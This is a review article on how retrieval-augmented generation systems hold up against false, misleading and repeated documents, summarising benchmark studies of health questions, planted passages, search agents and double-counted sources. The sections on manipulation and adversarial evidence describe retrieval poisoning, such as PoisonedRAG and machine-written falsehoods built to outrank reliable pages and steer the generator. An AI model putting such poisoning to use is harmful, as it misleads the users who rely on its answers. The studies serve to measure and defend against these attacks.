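# Robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to misinformation, dependent sources and distribution shift

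## How a question is answered from retrieved text, and what robustness means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches documents for each question, and a language model called the generator reads them and writes the answer. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do company assistants that answer from internal files. The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who joined a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They noted that a model working alone cannot easily revise what it learned in training, and that its statements are hard to trace to a source. An index helps with both problems because its owner can replace the documents and readers can inspect them. But the answers then depend on what the documents say. A RAG system is robust to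 the extent that its answers stay correct when the documents are false, copy one another, are in another language, or cover a subject or period the system was not built for.

### From query to citation

The documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, which lets its Claude models search the web, gives an example in which a user asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The model writes the query "claude shannon birth date", and the search returns a Wikipedia page with its address, title and a page date of April 30, 2025. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the page's address for that sentence.

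The example leaves out most of the machinery. Before anyone asks anything, the operator of a typical system cuts the documents into passages and builds an index of them; Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. The retriever then ranks passages against the query. Word-overlap search, usually with a formula known as BM25, gives a passage credit for each query word it contains, and more credit for rare words, so that "Shannon" counts for more than "date". Vector search works differently: a neural network turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers (vectors), and training brings a question close to the passages that answer it. In the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of passage z for question x is

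p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

where q(x) is the vector of the question and d(z) that of the passage. Vector search can match "birth date" to a sentence that only has the word "born", which BM25 would miss. Neither score has a term for truth. A page that puts Shannon's birth in the wrong year, in otherwise identical words, would rank about as high as the correct one.

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each shortlisted passage together and sorts the list again. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline with a reranker for checking factual claims. They split the pages from the top 20 Google results and the top 20 Bing results into paragraphs, then passed these to a commercial reranker. Even after reranking, about half of the passages had no clear stance on the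 claim or too little information to settle it.

The k highest-ranked passages, the top k, go into the generator's prompt together with the question. In the original design the system weighed them by an explicit formula:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages.

The generator computes the probability of the answer y given each passage separately, and the system adds up these probabilities, each weighted by the retriever's score. Two copies of one text therefore count twice. Current systems commonly put all the passages into one prompt, so the weighing (the aggregation step) happens inside the generator, where the weights can't be read directly. Some of those weights have little to do with content. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tests seven models on conflicting passages and finds a consistent bias towards evidence that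 comes earlier.

Citation is the last step, and a citation can be perfectly accurate and still lead to a false page.

One search was enough for Shannon's birth date. In the procedure that Anthropic describes, the model decides when to search and may search several times within one request. A system that works in such a loop is often called an agent, and its decisions about when to search can be good or bad. If it skips the search, retrieved documents can neither mislead nor correct it. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models a retrieval tool and let them decide whether to use it. Claude and Gemini models called it more than 99% of the time, while GPT-5 called it only 33% of the time.

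An agent's later queries also depend on its earlier results. After reading a false report, it may search for details of that report and find pages that repeat it, or it may find a contradiction and look for a better source. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) treats single-round tests as a lower bound on what systems with active verification could achieve. But it tested no agents, and an agent that keeps searching for details of a false report could perform below that bound.

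### Parametric knowledge and knowledge conflict

A generator also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and can use to answer questions without retrieved text. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Smaller models have less of this knowledge and so gain more from retrieval. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that retrieved text significantly improved the smaller models of its day.

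Once a model has both its own knowledge and a set of passages, they can disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the standard names for these knowledge conflicts. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, the passages contradict each other. (Models can also contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, but that happens without any retrieval.)

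No fixed rule settles every context-memory conflict. A model that always relied on what it learned in training would reject accurate updates along with false claims. If a web page wrongly gives Shannon's birth year as 1961, the model should answer from memory. If the question is who runs a company today and the passage is from last week, the model's memory is probably out of date. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a prevalent cause of such conflicts.

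Conflicts between passages also need to be sorted by cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates conflicts caused by outdated information or misinformation, where the system has to pick the correct answer, from differences of opinion, where there may be no single correct answer. With a plain prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately in 74% of conflicts involving outdated or false information and 36% of conflicts of opinion.

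How often a passage contradicts the model's memory depends heavily on the passage's source. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Hagström and colleagues found conflicts in 97% of the supporting passages in one synthetic test set and 58% of those they collected mostly from real searches. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with their description of knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved text, but the difference between the two figures suggests that artificial test sets exaggerate the problem.

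Researchers only partly understand what happens inside a model when its context conflicts with its memory. Earlier work found that some attention heads, small components that move information between words, favour the context, while others favour the memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Li et al., 2025) showed that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. An engineer therefore cannot count on making a model more sceptical of its retrieved passages by adjusting one head.

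### Robustness as a comparison of three scores

The simplest way to measure robustness is to ask the same questions without retrieval, with clean passages and with polluted ones. In an invented example, a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval, 85 with clean passages and 45 with polluted passages. Clean retrieval adds 25 points. Polluting the passages then lowers the score by 40 points, leaving it 15 points below the score without retrieval.

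All three scores are necessary. A system that ignored its passages would score 60 with or without pollution, but there would be no reason to run the search. The scores also give a break-even point. Suppose that a share s of the questions get polluted passages and the rest get clean ones, with hard and easy questions spread evenly over both. Expected accuracy is then 85 − 40s, so with these invented numbers retrieval improves on the score of 60 without it as long as s is below 0.625.

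Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model turned each question into a short reference article, then wrote corrupted versions. In the version most relevant here, a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, but the tone stayed authoritative.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean passages | Passages with a false answer | Clean and corrupted mixed | Break-even share |
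|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% | 79% |

The false-answer column averages three levels of severity, and the last column applies the break-even arithmetic to the first three scores. With false passages, every model scores lower than it does without retrieval, although for Opus 4.6 the difference is under four points and within the margin of error. The models score about the same with clean passages. Parametric knowledge doesn't predict how much false passages lower a model's score. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Opus 4.6 without retrieval, but it drops 70 points from its clean score when the passages are false, compared with 25 for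 Opus 4.6. Llama drops even more than Qwen, but its break-even share is high because its score without retrieval is so low.

The scores in the mixed column are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. About 79% of what the models read there was corrupted documents, but half of the corrupted versions were of types meant to leave the right answer in place or only to remove useful content. The clean scores also make the models look better than they would with most real archives, because each clean article restates an exam question along with its correct answer, and few real archives contain such articles.

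Models cope much better with ordinary search errors. Cao and colleagues used unaltered results from BM25 and a vector retriever on Wikipedia and other curated collections, and compared answers with and without retrieval question by question. Total scores can hide how many answers changed, since a fall from 60 to 45 could mean 15 correct answers lost and none gained, or 40 lost and 25 gained. For all 11 models, the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it in more than 75% of comparisons. Robustness was lower for long answers to customer-support questions. Because these collections contain mostly reliable text, the results show how models handle irrelevant passages but provide little evidence about how they handle false ones.

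Accuracy also leaves out the questions that neither the model nor the passages can answer. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness so that the system should abstain on these questions.

### Where failures enter

A fault at one stage affects the next. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some retrieved passages with random ones. As the share of replaced passages rose from 10% to 30%, the rate at which the retriever delivered a relevant passage fell from 0.71 to 0.56. Fewer useful passages then reached the prompt, and answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The decline was gradual. Random passages are a mild test, though, and the conditions that worry operators arise at different stages.

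The retriever ranks passages by relevance rather than accuracy, so it can return false content, which does harm when the generator accepts it. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that at least one is misleading. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of Reddit discussions for evidence on political claims. The system returned at least one misleading document for 21% of the claims when it retrieved one passage, and for 45% when it retrieved five.

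Dependent sources can pass the reading stage, since each passage may faithfully copy the one before, but they cause harm at aggregation. If five websites copy one faulty biography of Shannon, they can fill all five places in the prompt. The generator then receives five passages that agree but together carry little more information than a single report.

A change of language can interfere with retrieval, reading and citation. The search may miss good documents that are not in the question's language. The generator may interpret text less accurately in some languages than in others, and the system may cite pages in certain languages more often, regardless of what they contain.

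When the subject changes, retrieval gets worse first, because a vector retriever learned from other material how to match questions to passages. A change of date affects reading more than retrieval, because a passage may be accurate for its own year and wrong for the year in question. In one case from the Reddit collection, the model took a document about the start of the COVID pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010.

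### Error, framing and manipulation

Some false content comes from accidental errors, which build up in any archive. The corruptions that Yang and colleagues designed represent common ones: outdated values, digits lost in typing or scanning, clutter, and contradictory statements from two departments. In their tests, wrong answers and contradictions lowered scores severely, while numeric typos lowered them by about 3 to 10 points on average. Their finding that clutter was almost harmless is doubtful, because Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 42% without retrieval, reached 96% on the milder versions of passages that were supposed to contain only uninformative filler. Many of those passages must still have revealed the answer.

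Text can mislead without containing a false sentence. Zeng and colleagues describe Reddit posts that distort through omission or biased presentation. All eight models they tested, now mostly superseded, judged claims less accurately with retrieved posts than without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% without documents to 68.6% with five retrieved posts, and to 36.0% with misleading posts alone. The drop to 68.6% is the fairer measure, because a post counted as misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the drop to 36.0% partly reflects how the posts were selected.

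Deliberate manipulation means writing text so that a RAG system will find and repeat it. The text must rank high for the chosen question and then steer the generator to the desired answer. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that plants passages optimised for this purpose, succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to Yang and colleagues. A second source will often expose an accidental error in the first, because two typists seldom make the same mistake. This protection fails if a manipulator publishes both sources.

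## What false and misleading documents do to the answer

A false passage changes an answer in the same way as a true one. The retriever ranks it high because it matches the question, the passage states an answer directly, and the generator treats the text in its prompt as authoritative.

Ranking can even favour the false text. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, pooled reliable and unreliable web documents on health questions with false ones that a language model had written to outrank reliable pages. The machine-written falsehoods made up 77 to 79% of the documents, but they filled 92 to 94% of the top ten places after a reranker had sorted the passages. (Longer documents yield more passages, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

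A false page can state an answer directly, while a careful medical page may describe trials, doses and exceptions and leave the reader to work out the answer. The generator tends to accept the false answer because it is usually prompted to answer from the retrieved passages. People who plant false passages exploit this tendency. They don't need access to the model if they can add documents to the collection it searches.

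How often the model's answer follows the false passage depends on what the model learned in training, where the passage appears, how the user words the question, and whether the prompt includes an instruction to trust the documents.

### One document and one health question

Amirshahi and colleagues tested the reading stage alone by skipping retrieval and giving the generator one chosen document per question. They took their questions from two collections of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2020 collection covers COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 collection covers health in general. Human assessors had marked documents as helpful if they were credible and agreed with medical consensus, and as harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers kept the 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 general health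 questions that had both kinds of document, and added six types of machine-written false text.

The six models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each response reached the correct conclusion about the treatment's effectiveness. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six models when the user phrased the question neutrally.

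| Document in the prompt | COVID-19 questions | General health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3–95.3% | 63.0–88.9% |
| Helpful | 91.2–95.3% | 92.6–98.7% |
| Harmful, written by people | 57.9–80.2% | 33.7–43.4% |
| Harmful, rewritten by a model | 68.5–90.7% | 52.4–60.7% |
| Harmful, paraphrased by a model | 65.9–85.5% | 55.0–62.9% |
| Helpful, with its facts inverted | 64.3–82.9% | 27.9–38.0% |
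| Generated after falsehoods on other questions | 42.0–73.6% | 15.3–25.3% |
| Generated after falsehoods on the same question | 23.8–59.1% | 2.2–6.5% |
| Invented from scratch | 14.5–31.1% | 0.4–4.4% |

On general health questions, a model's accuracy could range from almost 0% to almost 100% depending on the one document it was given. GPT-5 scored 81.6% with no document, 98.7% with a helpful one and 2.6% with an invented one. The larger models had little advantage here. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the six without a document but scored only 4.4% with invented ones.

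Amirshahi and colleagues argue that rewritten and paraphrased falsehoods are weak because they inherit the limits of their originals, but that can't explain why they did less damage than the originals. Perhaps rewriting softened the false claims. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if each document were independent evidence, although eight or nine documents share each question.

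Every model was more vulnerable to harmful documents on general health questions than on COVID-19 questions. With a harmful document written by people, GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% on the COVID-19 questions and 37.7% on the general ones. Without a document, it had scored about the same on both sets (86.3% and 88.9%), so the gap is not explained by how many answers it already knew. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against COVID-19 misinformation, but they did not test this. The COVID-19 collection contains news articles from the early months of the pandemic, while the other contains general web pages, so the false COVID-19 documents may just have been less convincing.

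The researchers asked each question in three ways. For example, the neutral version of one question asks whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it does. In the correct-premise version, the user says a doctor recommended it as a treatment and asks how it works. In the wrong-premise version, the user has heard that it treats eczema, doesn't believe it and asks the model to agree. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the premise was correct and 66.7% when it was wrong. A harmful document lowered these scores to 50.9% and 32.6%. A helpful document raised them to 97.4% and 93.0%, nearly closing the gap.

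A wrong premise did not always lower scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on harmful COVID-19 documents, at 71.2%, when the user's premise was wrong. The design also combines a premise with an appeal to a doctor's authority. For treatments that don't work, the doctor takes the wrong position, so the results can't show how much of the effect comes from the doctor.

### True and false evidence together

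Adding a true document undoes only part of the harm from a false one. On general health questions with a correct premise, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% with no documents and 1.7% with only an invented document. Adding a helpful document to the invented one raised the score to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second, a difference within the margin of error.

With ten passages, the answers followed the majority. Eight helpful passages and two false ones often gave a perfect score. Eight invented passages and two helpful ones gave a score of 4.35% on general health questions, even when the premise was correct. However, the larger group always came first in the prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their order.

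*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the mixture in smaller steps. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then read three passages per question and was told to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows how many of the previously correct answers became incorrect.

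| False passages among the three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that passages that were supposed to be correct already spoiled more than a third of the answers. Yigit-Sert found these passages automatically, by searching Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer, and notes that some may have been noisy or incomplete. Yigit-Sert also graded how confidently each wrong answer was worded, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). For both models, wrong answers averaged about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the errors with clean passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. Unhelpful passages therefore mainly made the models less sure, while false passages led them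 to state falsehoods outright. In one example, a model changed its figure for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion once two of its three passages were false.

The sample is too small to show how many false passages it takes to dominate the answer. Llama's apparent improvement when the number of false passages rises from two to three is a difference of about one question.

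Yigit-Sert's false passages came from a language model. In the Reddit experiment on political claims, people had written the posts for their own reasons, and retrieval still lowered every model's accuracy. Text therefore doesn't have to be designed against a RAG system to make retrieval harmful. Human annotators consistently did better than the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about six points in the Reddit experiment, far less than the 51 points GPT-4.1 lost in the health study to one harmful document on general health. The tasks differ, and so does the amount of misleading text. Retrieval returned no misleading post for many of the political claims, while every answer in that health condition depended on a harmful document.

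### One false article at the top of an agent's results

Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent can check a doubtful article by searching again. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They used GPT-5 to generate four small artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, full of invented companies, studies and legal cases. They dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions on which the agents had almost no parametric knowledge to draw on.

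Each agent could search and read full articles for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article, written for the question, at the top of the first set of search results. The true articles remained available, and several independent ones supported each true claim. The false article usually had no support from other articles and cited studies that appeared nowhere else in the artificial web.

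With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models failed almost every question with or without it. The agents hardly searched more when the article was present, and their stated confidence stayed high. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the article. More searching would not always have helped, since in one run GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

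People who used the same search tool, without knowing which condition they were in, scored 98% under ordinary conditions and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur tested only a small sample on one of the four webs, so the scores are useful mainly as evidence that the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the false article had so much influence because the agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they tried the article only in first place. It also had an advantage in content, because it addressed the question directly, while an agent had to combine several true articles to get the complete answer. Moving the same article to fifth place, or putting an equally direct true article first, would help to separate the two explanations. Shah and Ozgur call their result a lower bound on vulnerability, which seems wrong because the false article had the most prominent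 position on the page.

All six models are OpenAI's, from 2025 or earlier, and they were given a plain prompt with no added procedure for checking sources. The results therefore don't show how well newer agents would do, or agents whose developers require a second source before they answer. The audits covered later test public chatbots as people use them.

### Telling the model how far to trust its documents

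In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction while keeping the question and documents fixed. (*RAGStress*, by Yang and colleagues, is separate work.) They took passages that supported the correct answer and edited one assertion in each to support a particular wrong answer. Under the strict policy, the model had to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. Under the soft policy, it could use the documents but was supposed to prefer its own knowledge where they conflicted with well-known facts.

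Their main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = (questions in K that now get the planted wrong answer) / (all questions in K),

where K is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents. This leaves out errors that the model would have made anyway, as well as errors other than the planted one. In one case from Llama 3 8B, the model answered "Tomb Raider" without documents and kept this answer under the soft policy. Under the strict policy, with the same edited passage, it answered "Uncharted".

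Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems. The table gives misleading rates on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage.

| Systems | Soft policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Seven models used through an API, average | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average | 24.5% | 37.0% |
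| Four search agents, average | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Across three question collections, the strict policy raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. It also raised the rate for every system on medical exam questions, and two rewordings of the instructions gave similar gaps in the models that Zhou and colleagues checked. Models can be expected to follow documents more when told to, but the size of the effect matters to operators because "answer only from the documents" is a natural instruction to write when trying to stop a model from making things up.

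These rates are much lower than the failure rates in the health study. The API models are mostly newer, and one altered sentence is less persuasive than a whole page arguing for a falsehood. The measure also counts only questions that the model could already answer, but that ability did not fully protect it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the planted answer to about one in 17 of these questions when the instructions allowed it to overrule the documents.

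The search agents did worst, although their developers had trained them to find and use information. That training may have made them rely more on whatever the search returns. Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this training, since the agents differ from the other systems in other ways, and live search was off during the test.

The answer's position in the passage mattered less than the instruction. Under the strict policy, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the answer was near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A follow-up on 300 questions with each of two models confirmed that the end was more influential than the middle under the strict policy, by about 10 points. Under the soft policy, the differences were within the margin of error. These results do not establish a general rule about position. Other researchers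 found a bias towards earlier evidence, but it concerns the order of passages, and Shah and Ozgur's result concerns the order of search results.

### Resisting falsehood and accepting correction

If distrust of documents protects a model from falsehoods, it could also stop the model from learning that it is wrong. Suppose that a document would correct the model on a share c of questions and mislead it on a share h. Let t₁ be the probability that the model switches to the document's answer when the document is right, and t₂ the probability that it switches when the document is wrong. Retrieval then changes accuracy on these questions by

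c · t₁ − h · t₂.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the documents could correct a model's answer on 100 and mislead it on 50. If the model switches to the documents' answer 80% of the time whether or not they are right, it gains 80 correct answers and loses 40. If a new instruction lowers both rates to 40%, it gains 40 and loses 20. The instruction halves the harm, but it also halves the net benefit, from 40 answers to 20. In an archive that misleads the model more often than it corrects it, the same instruction would improve accuracy. To reduce the harm without losing the benefit, a model must switch more readily for true documents than for false ones.

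The health study suggests that some models follow a document almost regardless of whether it is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 70.4% of general health questions correctly without a document, 97.4% with a helpful one and 0.9% with an invented one. GPT-5 was misled less often on COVID-19 questions, answering 94.8% correctly with helpful documents and 31.1% with invented ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested the trade-off directly on two small models, using 500 trivia questions. When a model had answered a question correctly without a passage, they measured how often a passage edited to include a false answer led it to give that answer. For the remaining questions, they measured how often an unedited passage led it to the correct answer.

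| Model | False answer accepted, soft | False answer accepted, strict | Correction accepted, soft | Correction accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

In this test, the strict policy made both models more likely to accept false information than the soft policy did, and it did not measurably improve correction. The margins of error are consistent with a gain of at most 1.0 point for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. Across all 500 questions, Llama scored 2.4 points lower under the strict policy even with unedited passages.

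The result may not apply widely, because the test contains few hard cases. A model that gets a trivia question wrong often doesn't strongly favor any answer, so it readily follows a passage that supplies one. The soft policy also told the models to overrule documents only on well-known facts. The trade-off should be sharpest when a model strongly favors an outdated answer, for instance about who runs a company, and trivia questions seldom test that. Both models were small and compressed, and nobody checked by hand that the edited passages in this test made sense.

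The soft policy, which lets models rely on their own knowledge, may reduce the benefit of correct evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave medical questions to all fifteen systems. With unedited evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on the English exam under the strict policy and 88.7% under the soft one. It had scored 90.5% with no documents, so the soft policy seems to have cancelled the benefit of the evidence. But the pattern was not general. GPT-5.6 gained only one point from the strict policy on the same exam, GLM-5.2 lost 2.7, and the seven API models gained 1.9 on average. The strict policy also raised the misleading rate for those seven models by 12.8 points.

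An instruction about how much to trust documents applies before the model has seen whether a particular document deserves that trust. To accept corrections and still reject falsehoods, the model needs evidence about the document, such as who published it and whether an independent source confirms it. Shah and Ozgur's agents had access to such evidence but seldom used it well.

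## How repeated and dependent reports are counted as evidence

Whether a second report confirms the first depends on where its author got the information. If two newspapers send their own reporters to a flood and both write that 40 people died, the second figure is a check on the first. If the second newspaper copied the first, it would have repeated the figure even if it was wrong. In either case, the retriever may return both articles, giving the generator two passages that agree. Researchers can use statistics to calculate fairly exactly how much evidence such agreement provides, and compare models' behaviour with the result.

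### What dependent reports are worth

Suppose that k outlets each estimate the death toll, and that each estimate is the true number plus an error. The errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 all the outlets make the same error. The average of the k estimates has an error variance of

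(σ²/k) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For n independent estimates, the variance of the average is σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Six reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones. Collecting more such reports hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

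The assumptions are strong because real outlets differ in accuracy and some pairs are more closely linked than others. An operator also sees the articles but not their errors, so ρ is usually a guess.

For true-or-false claims, the calculation uses odds. Suppose the two possible answers are equally likely at the start and each source gives the right one 65% of the time. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Suppose also that a retriever returns seven passages, of which five are copies of one false report and two are independent reports of the truth. A reader who treats all seven as independent has three more reports for the false answer than against it, which gives it odds of 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, and a probability of about 0.87. A reader who counts the five copies as one report has one report for the false answer and two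 against it, which gives it a probability of 0.35. A manipulator would need only three copies to make the first reader favour the false answer.

A verbatim copy adds no evidence because, given the original, it would read the same whether the claim was true or false. A noisy retelling can add some. Suppose that three reporters interview the same witness in a loud room, and any of them may mishear. If the second reporter's account matches the first, the first reporter is less likely to have misheard, but the match is not evidence that the witness was right. After a few matching accounts, what the witness said is nearly certain, so another account adds almost nothing.

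Shao and colleagues calculated these additions for reports that are each right 65% of the time. In the table, one unit is the evidence from one independent report, and the correlation is between the correctness of two reports from the same witness.

| Correlation | Added by second matching report | Added by third matching report | Value of all three | Value by the formula for numerical estimates |
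|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The formula for numerical estimates is a fair approximation for true-or-false claims, though at middle levels of correlation it slightly overstates how many independent reports the accounts are worth. At a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of matching accounts would be worth only about 1.77 independent reports. With that many accounts, the reader knows what the witness said, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the witness, who is about 75% reliable, was right.

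A retelling of a witness's account is useful only to a reader who hasn't heard the witness. Similarly, if the original article is already in the prompt, a paraphrase of it adds no evidence, however different its wording. But republication can add evidence if the second outlet checks the story first and would have dropped it had the check failed, because the second article is then partly an independent report.

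The effective number also does not measure how accurate the sources are. A report from a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19, almost as much as five independent reports from sources that are right 65% of the time. Fifty copies of one careful investigation can therefore be stronger evidence than three independent guesses.

People also treat related reports as if they were independent, an error economists call correlation neglect. In 2019, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil described an "illusion of consensus", a failure to distinguish true consensus from false.

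### Paraphrases compared with distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA to test whether models make the same mistake. It contains 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between the two sides. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and the documents came from Google searches. Naphade left out web addresses and publication dates, so a model could recognise a repeated source only from the text.

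Naphade tested repetition on 200 of the questions. Each model first answered without documents, then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer, either distinct documents or rewordings of a single one. The table shows how often the answer flipped and, when it did, how many documents it took on average.

| Model | Flipped, distinct documents | Flipped, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
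|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in every model, yet distinct documents needed fewer attempts on average. Both can be true because the averages in the last two columns leave out every answer that never flipped. In an invented example with 100 questions, distinct documents flip 45 answers at the first document and 15 at the second, then no more. That makes 60 flips with an average of 1.25 documents. Paraphrases flip 40 answers at the first document, 15 at the second and another 15 at the fourth. That makes 70 flips, but the late ones raise the average to 1.86. In Naphade's results for Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents likewise flipped more answers when there were only one or two, but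 paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were consensus. The comparison of flip rates is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the average question has only four or five documents on each side. Many questions may have had too few distinct documents to reach the limit of ten, whereas a language model could generate enough paraphrases to reach it. The distinct documents were also not necessarily independent, since documents from different websites can share an origin.

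The averages for paraphrases are better evidence of overcounting. An average of about two means that some answers stayed the same after the model read the first version of a document, then changed when it read the same content in other words. Those later versions should have added no weight. Some may have been clearer than the first, but that is unlikely to explain the same pattern in four models.

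The questions are contentious by design, so a flipped answer isn't necessarily wrong. The experiment measures how much documents change a model's answers, and most of the change should come from the first document in a set of paraphrases.

Repetition changed the models' answers less often when the prompt already contained one document for each answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster than additional distinct documents did. The smaller models did not show this pattern consistently, and in some tests paraphrases still had a stronger effect than distinct documents.

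Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. The request came after the model had given an answer, so the result may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Users also cannot reliably find the problem by asking the model what persuaded it. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would most change its decision, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the correct document for 26% of the questions.

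### Repetition against a more credible source

In GroupQA, models don't see who published each document. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put the publisher in the prompt, which let them test how models respond when repetition and source credibility conflict. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

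Schuster and colleagues gave models prompts that each contained two short tables about an invented person, place or product, so the models had no parametric knowledge of the subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. One table might be attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media user with a name like "@GrantedMortal7505". The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the source names, and they presented every pair of tables in both orders.

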